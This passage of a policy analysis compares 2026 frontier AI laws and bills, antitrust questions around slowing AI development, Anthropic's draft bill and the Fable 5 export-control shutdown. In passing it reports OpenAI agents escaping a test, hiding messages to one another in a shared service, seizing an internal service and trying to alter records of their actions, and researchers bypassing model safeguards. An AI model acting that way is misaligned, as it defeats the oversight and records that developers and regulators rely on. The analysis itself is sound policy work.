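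Some bills leave this gap open. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and counts only incidents outside structured tests. It would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, because the main model escaped during a test and OpenAI never meant to release it.

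The EU's AI Act mainly regulates general-purpose models that a company puts on the market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether writing the code for a future product is essential to it. California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. It applies once a company has begun training a large enough model, and it requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using such models internally.

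### Laws already enacted

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act is much broader, and its rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, had not yet taken effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | The largest frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of AI systems and general-purpose models, and deployers |
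| Duties on the organisation | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Hire independent auditors, disclose risks and report incidents | Manage risks, keep records, report serious incidents |
| Duties tied to the model | Publish a report on each new frontier model and assess its catastrophic risks | Assess catastrophic risks | Assess catastrophic risks | Document every general-purpose model, and test and secure those with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
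| Duties on deployers | None | None | None | Human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Within the states' range of $1 million to $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most duties; €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits not yet required in December 2026 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems |

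All three states use model size to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and revenue or scale to decide how much each developer has to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus across American bills and the EU's AI Act on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A framework usually sets out how a company tests its models and when it would hold one back. Publishing it binds the company, but most of its content is about the systems.

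The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid control or monitoring. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it only because the agents tried to alter the records of their actions, and lawyers could dispute whether even that qualifies. The federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June did not require actual harm, but it left out deception. A better definition would include both near misses and deception.

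State penalties are small for companies of this size. The EU could fine a developer that earns $20 billion a year up to $600 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. *A View From DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the June draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under that draft, a company that concealed an incident for 30 days could have been fined up to $30 million.

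California has started to add to SB 53 with two laws that will create a system of independent organisations to check AI models and a public register of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), experts appointed by Newsom recommended on 18 November that the state go further by writing the safety standards itself, requiring independent tests throughout training and deployment, ordering emergency shutdowns, and limiting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such a limit would apply directly to the developer in the example above, even if it never sold a model.

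### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Washington that would create national rules for frontier developers. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
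| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | Outside review, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before each advanced model's release | Government standards that models must meet |
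| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Trahan and Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, and those that had spent more on AI development would have heavier duties. The spending total would cover the previous 36 months and include related companies, which makes it harder to avoid the heavier duties by splitting a company or postponing a purchase. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a similar mixture of triggers a sensible intermediate step.

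An under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July bill would also have stopped states from adding new duties in some areas. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Trahan has since changed the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the new version.

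Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Requiring a licence before release is a strict system-directed rule, and it protects the public more than disclosure would. On its own, however, it would not apply to a developer that never releases its model.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with that developer directly by having government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against others, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without proving that a manager ordered the attack. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's models improved, or how much computing and other resources went into them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. In her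 office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could add their own protections.

Most of the bill's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not have to follow most of it until September 2028. Passage that soon is unlikely, because the bill will expire and need to be reintroduced if Congress has not passed it by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

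### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) lists five principles for the law Amodei would like: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up.

Under the proposal described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access". A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and it would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

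Embedded evaluators observe the developer, while thresholds restrict its systems. The waiting period involves both, since it applies to a model but restricts only what the developer does with it. If a developer had to wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, it could produce at most about four successive models a year, even if training took no time. The wait would give people time to examine each model, but it would not ensure that anyone did.

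Amodei also says that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He therefore treats making companies careful and making systems safe as parts of the same problem, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that care is enough. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps show that some of his proposals are practical, but a law would have to apply to companies that would not take them voluntarily. Anthropic has separately shown lawmakers its own draft bill.

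### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart (2026) argue that rules for a few frontier companies may be needed today but will be "wholly incomplete" without broader laws on technology. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that help them finish software on time but make every later change more expensive. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that governments accumulate a similar debt when they regulate new technology with laws written for something else.

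In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent and less stable than a statute. Without a published standard, developers cannot prepare to comply and the public cannot judge whether the government was right to lift the restriction.

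Most of the debt is much older. In 1973 a government advisory committee recommended a code that would ban secret databases, let people see and correct their own records, and allow organisations to use data only for the purpose they had collected it for. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. It then regulated companies one sector or scandal at a time. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee.

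AI companies depend on the markets that Congress left unregulated. They train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, rent computing from cloud companies, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. A few large technology companies control much of this data, computing and distribution, and they are also among Anthropic's biggest investors, suppliers and customers. A developer could pass every safety audit and still train on personal data that people never agreed to share. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would require safety tests and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data.

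The comparison with software goes too far in one respect, because bad code can stop programmers from adding anything new, while Congress can require incident reports without first passing a privacy law. Congress has put off a general privacy law for half a century, so waiting for a complete reform would be dangerous if frontier models are improving quickly. Privacy and competition rules would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

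Their argument is strongest on the need for a capable agency. An incident report is useful only if somebody can read, understand and act on it. Nobody at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach for almost 36 hours. A single privacy law could both make a company's chatbot less manipulative and make it harder for a government to buy data on its opponents.

### A FINRA for AI

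The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American brokers, which buy and sell shares for clients. In summer 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

Regulation by a private body is attractive because people who understand the technology would write and enforce the rules. The body could hire engineers at higher salaries than a government department can usually pay and change its tests as models improved. Its members would agree to inspections and to penalties for breaking the rules.

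But FINRA enforces federal securities laws that have developed over nearly a century, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says self-regulation can be a small part of a broader framework but not a substitute for one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC supervising it.

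If a FINRA for AI found that one of its members had restarted a test after its agents took over an internal service, as OpenAI did in July, it could fine or expel the company. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot deal with the public, because federal law requires most brokers to belong, but an AI developer could leave and continue training models. The body would also have only a handful of important members, and losing one might leave it without the money to inspect the others. The proposal could therefore help carry out a law such as the FRONTIER Act, with the Commerce Department in the SEC's place, but it could not replace such a law.

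The White House accord relies even more on the companies. Trump signed it in September with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Hashim and colleagues report that a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

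That deadline could have a real effect, since a company that promised the president it would hire an auditor may not want to be the only one that hasn't. But hiring an auditor is easier than accepting an unwelcome finding. Illinois can penalise a developer that breaks its audit law, whereas under the accord a company could ignore its auditor and face little more than embarrassment. If Congress later makes audits compulsory, the auditors may still be useful because they will already have experience inside the companies.

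### What the laws combine and what they omit

These laws and bills already address developers and their systems together. The three state laws all require disclosure and incident reports. California's also protects whistleblowers, and Illinois's adds independent audits, which all three federal bills would require in some form. Each duty applies to a company but can reveal a problem with a model. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own testing plan learns about both the managers and the test results. Similarly, a protected employee could report a model that evades monitoring or a chief executive who wants the model to obey him alone.

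Deployers receive much less attention. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act put its lightest requirements on companies that only use other companies' AI and left deployment and use largely to the states. One law does not have to cover everything. The EU put its rules for developers and deployers into a single Act, while California has separate laws on frontier safety, privacy, deepfakes, workers and the state government's own use of AI. Separate laws are easier to pass and amend, but they can leave some harms uncovered, and a victim may struggle to find out which law applies.

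Market power is the larger omission, because a developer could comply with every state law in the table and still own the data centres that its rivals need. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to separate the companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems, as Congress separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that Amazon would have to give up either its infrastructure or its AI systems. Her plan would also require federal charters and safety tests, so lawmakers can combine rules on ownership with rules on AI systems. The Sanders-Casar ban would require charters too, but neither proposal has come close to passing.

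The main duties in the three federal bills also apply to companies that develop AI, not to officials who use it. A president could obey all three bills and still buy a tested, licensed and audited model and use it to choose which opponents to prosecute. O'Keefe's plan for Congress to approve such uses in advance would fill part of that gap, and the bills' approach to frontier developers would not prevent Congress from adopting it.

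## Whether AI safety rules give more power to large companies and governments

A law that can stop a dangerous model must give someone the power to stop models. A president could use that power against a company that had criticised him, and a large developer might welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In such cases, reducing one danger could worsen the other, which makes them the hardest test of the view that controlling AI and holding powerful people to account support each other. In the toy model of *c* and *a*, a safety measure that greatly improved control still did slight harm overall because it made the people in charge less accountable. Several disputes in 2026 were about whether this would happen in practice.

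### Amodei's request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and hoped their governments would later reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

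An agreement among developers to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, and AI developers compete largely by improving their models. Amodei therefore wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, developers might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of their training runs and their use of AI to improve AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption rather than a narrow waiver.

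Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations would keep new competitors out. According to The Indian Express, he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind a waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

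Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration thought no antitrust exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Department of Justice's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that companies could make safe products without coordinating. Both views appear in an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analysis. OpenAI partly agreed. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver for such talks.

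Lehane is probably right about talks. But Amodei also wanted developers to limit their progress, which is a different matter in law.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have been leaving one another messages in a shared internal service and using the service to escape, as OpenAI's agents did. It sends two rivals a description of the messages, the flaw that let the agents out and a way to fix it. Each rival checks its own computers and continues developing models at whatever pace it chooses. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The companies in this example would be sharing similar technical facts without discussing their prices, costs or plans.

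Now suppose the three companies would each have released a better model every three months, but they agree to wait an extra three months each time. Customers then get six new models a year instead of twelve. Each company also has less reason to cut its prices, because it doesn't have to fear losing customers to a rival during the wait.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, including bare limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts don't consider their benefits. Holland & Knight think even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement in this category. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead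 to dangerous construction. The three developers would face less legal risk if they paid for joint safety research and each chose its own release dates.

Any one of the three developers could legally wait three months on its own, but it might lose customers to the other two, which is why Amodei wants developers to slow down together. The agreement would help safety by removing the pressure to compete, which antitrust law exists to preserve. Kanter's claim that companies can be careful without coordinating is therefore most convincing for a company that could fall behind without serious harm.

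Many useful conversations fall between the two examples. If a developer warns its rivals that its next model, due in March, can break into banks, it also tells them about the model's capabilities and release date. According to the Mondaq article, discussing capabilities and release dates comes closer to breaking the law than reporting a particular threat. European competition law draws a similar distinction. Huijts concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that developers may be able to discuss common safety standards if these do not keep new companies out.

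On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, executives would have reason to avoid asking in public whether a safety measure was legal.

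Official guidance would help with warnings. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. But guidance covers only what the agencies will do, so it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses.

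A law that slowed every frontier developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree with one another to obey it. Amodei wrote in the same essay that regulation was the most effective way to pace AI, since it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. The antitrust dispute is a strong argument against letting companies set the pace privately, but a much weaker one against letting Congress do it. The dispute does not settle Ferguson's other worry, that the regulations themselves would protect the largest companies.

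### Who can afford to comply

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sincerely believed their warnings. Albergotti may well be right, but an executive can be sincere and still support a rule that happens to hurt competitors.

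Rules favour large companies when compliance costs every company about the same. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, a similar contract would cost $200 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year and 40% for one that takes in $500 million. A law need not require anything so expensive, but even a $5 million audit could ruin a start-up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that nobody can afford to sell generic versions of their medicines.

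Exempting small companies answers the objection that safety laws would crush start-ups, as long as legislators keep the exemptions in the final text. Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer with $400 million in annual AI revenue and an $800 million research budget would have no duties, even if it trained very large models. California also exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Amodei had repeatedly argued that rules should not burden small AI companies.

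Exempting small companies from safety rules does not remove every advantage the rules give large ones. A company just below a threshold might stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival to avoid the cost of crossing it. Phasing in the duties would make this less likely. The exemptions also leave any dangerous models that small companies train unregulated, and legislators cannot close this gap completely without making those companies pay for at least some tests.

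Some of the largest companies ask for strict rules, but Zuckerberg opposed a national regulator, and much of the industry tried to get Congress to override state laws. This suggests that strict rules don't reliably help the largest companies. Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules, which may benefit a company more than rules that burden its rivals. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation, then complained that his improvised restrictions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. They may just have wanted predictable rules.

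### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators check them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or at least 51 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

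Even then, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The July attack fell far below the threshold. To suspend the experimental model afterwards, officials would have had to persuade the judge that it was about to escape again and do vastly more damage.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state and local rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. Yet Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the companies could pay them directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

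In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would use rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Ramakrishnan, who had proposed regulating companies by their spending, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Bullock considered it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft gave officials little power to write new rules or shut models down in an emergency.

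Bullock also saw a respectable reason for that weakness. Those powers are the ones a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse. The requirement to go before a judge would protect Anthropic's revenue, but also any developer from political revenge. It would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly, so anyone who wants both control and accountability has to decide how much delay to accept.

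Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as an attempt to turn the company's published framework into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino's promise to revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi acknowledges that Amodei was publicly opposing broad preemption by December. The draft is therefore good evidence that a company can propose weaker rules in private than in public, but also that critics can push it to change them once they see the text.

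### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had reason to worry about how officials would use a power to suspend models. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon researchers then reportedly got around the safeguards and used the model for cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

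The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, having agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

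The legal basis was export control, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods to other countries. Officials can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former official Chris McGuire explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a restriction applies to it. The department did not have to publish the letter or set a general standard that other developers could read.

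The government had a case for acting quickly. If criminals could use the model to attack computer networks, a long public debate would have given them time to do so. A senior official told Politico that the government issued the order only after "begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another official, who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government did not disclose a specific threat.

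Meyer and Sitaraman consider such "presidential regulation" opaque, unstable, and less accountable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. In this case, voters could not tell which evidence had persuaded officials, and a private bargain ended the restrictions almost as suddenly as they had begun. Ball found the order "baffling", according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it cut off close allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

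The threat of another order can also influence companies that never receive one. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes such review as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI developers in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His department was still in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over what Claude should refuse to do, so other developers could reasonably wonder whether they might lose their export rights if they refused something.

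### Criteria, courts and narrow powers

Published criteria would limit this discretion without revealing how to misuse a model. For example, a rule might allow suspension if outsiders can reliably bypass a model's safeguards and the model gives attackers abilities that no other available model offers. Under that rule, Anthropic's claim about other models would have been central to the case. Officials could have shown the evidence to independent experts in private and published a short finding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* likewise calls for transparent, evidence-based enforcement under a framework provided by Congress.

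Courts can independently review the government's decisions, but they can be slow and often defer to the government on national security. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, two courts ruled months after the dispute began and reached different results. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but this review is a weak check if the judge sees only the government's evidence.

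Narrower powers would reduce the damage from a bad decision. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls usually target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas the June order shut off a whole service for a whole class of people. Officials could instead have ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5's cybersecurity functions until it repaired the safeguards. This would work only if the company could separate those functions from ordinary programming, and a misaligned model might be dangerous in everything it did. So the law would still need to let officials suspend an entire model, but with a higher standard of proof.

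### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could obey the order because Fable 5 ran on computers the company controlled. Some developers release a model's weights openly, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If Fable 5's weights had been public, those copies would have kept running despite the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Users can also retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can publish a warning but cannot take the model back.

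People who fear concentrated power see the same fact as an advantage. A foreign hospital that depended on Fable 5 lost it for 19 days because of one letter from Washington, while a hospital running an open model would have kept it. Open weights also let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission and let small companies build products without paying a rival. A president or chief executive would find it harder to keep useful AI from opponents who already had a copy, though attackers would have a copy too.

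Restricted access reverses these advantages. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered Mythos only to the US government and a few dozen other organisations, including security vendors and large technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Early access gave defenders a chance to repair those flaws before criminals could find them.

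Glasswing also gave the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. Suppose two security firms compete for a bank's business, and only one can search the bank's software with Mythos. The other may lose the contract even if its staff are better. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, cites an April analysis in ProMarket arguing that Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. This is a legal argument, not a court's finding, but it identifies a real problem because the developer chose the members and also profits from its relationships with them.

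The history of GPT-2 can support either side. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) cites this as a false alarm, because the model now looks primitive and did no great harm. But OpenAI released the full version about nine months later, so the harm from waiting was small and temporary. If the fear had been right, OpenAI could not have undone an early release. The argument for caution weakens the longer the wait lasts, because outsiders lose more each year and insiders grow more used to their privilege.

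A safety rule can also ban open models without mentioning them. If every developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its models, nobody could legally release weights. Limiting this duty to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would leave most open models legal. For models that fail, legislators would be putting control ahead of wider access. They should say so openly, and first consider what smaller companies, researchers and other countries would lose.

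### The case against new rules

Some critics want neither companies nor the government to gain power from AI safety laws. A commentary in The Blaze concedes that AI poses real risks but argues that large firms can more easily absorb compliance costs and influence common standards. It also warns that an international agreement might import other countries' restrictions on speech, since most governments are not bound by the First Amendment. On this view, politicians should demand specific evidence of danger before restricting an entire industry, and should not automatically gain more control each time a more powerful model appears.

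People can hold this position without believing that AI is harmless. They may think that forecasts of catastrophe are too uncertain to justify lasting powers, that officials will misuse those powers, and that competition and existing law will correct most mistakes. Sacks favours product liability, an alternative that ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discusses. A company would pay when its product injured someone, and officials in Washington would not decide in advance which models could exist. The June order supports the critics' fear of official discretion, and the draft bill supports their suspicion of companies that offer to write the law.

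*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, takes a more moderate position. It treats Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators as credible because the company gives something up by doing so, but expresses reservations about limits that would also bind its competitors. It questions whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of technology to stop an agent escaping from a badly configured sandbox. It recommends certified test environments, rapid reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases.

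The incidents of 2026 probably did not call for more complex rules, since better containment and earlier reporting would have largely dealt with them. But Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The critics are right to prefer simpler rules if containment improves as quickly as the agents do. Otherwise, liability would be inadequate, because a developer might be unable to pay for the damage.

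The case against new rules is also weaker because the government can restrict AI without them. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in June, but officials took a leading model away from hundreds of millions of people. They used old powers designed for other purposes, with fewer limits than a new statute could have imposed. Anyone who consistently opposes state control should therefore want Congress at least to restrict those powers, even if it creates no new ones.

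### Designs that reduce the conflict

Legislators could reduce much of the conflict by deciding carefully who holds each power and when it ends. The evidence for the designs in the table comes mostly from the failures of 2026 and from other industries, because few governments have tried them on frontier AI.

| Design | Evidence for it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress sets any limit on the pace of development | The consumers' lawsuit attacks a private agreement that no law or agency required | Companies may lobby for limits that suit them |
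| Antitrust agencies publish guidance on sharing warnings | The 2014 statement did this for cyberattacks | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Duties increase gradually with a developer's size | California already gives larger developers more duties | A small developer may build a dangerous model |
| An emergency suspension expires unless a judge renews it | The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 19 days under a private letter | A judge may defer to the government |
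| Restricted access has published entry rules and an end date | Glasswing helped defenders but let Anthropic choose them | The date may arrive before defenders have repaired the flaws |
| Developers pay a levy, and a public body assigns evaluators | American bank supervisors already rely partly on fees from banks | The public body may become too close to the industry |

The last design is particularly important because almost every proposal includes evaluators. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its income has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if its contract forbids tying payment to results. A levy would weaken that incentive, and larger developers could pay more. The levy would also help the government build its own expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, according to the ChinaTalk podcast. If the report of the Accenture contract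 is accurate, Anthropic is spending about 20 times as much each year on one evaluator.

Some evaluators would also need protection from the government. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners do not usually see technology that a president might want to use in a coup. An evaluator with access to a developer's most capable models could pass secrets to the White House or ignore a loyalty that officials had asked the developer to build into them. Legislators could require evaluators' reports to go to members of both parties in Congress as well as to the Commerce Department, and could protect evaluators from being fired for unwelcome findings.

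A model cannot be recalled once its weights are public. If a model could help thousands of people make a biological weapon, releasing its weights would be reckless, but leaving it under the sole control of one company or one president would also be dangerous. The most promising compromise is to give several independent bodies access, including some that answer to the political opposition, and require more than one of them to approve the model's most dangerous uses. This would slow decisions and increase the risk of theft, so it makes sense only for the few models whose abilities justify the delay and added risk.
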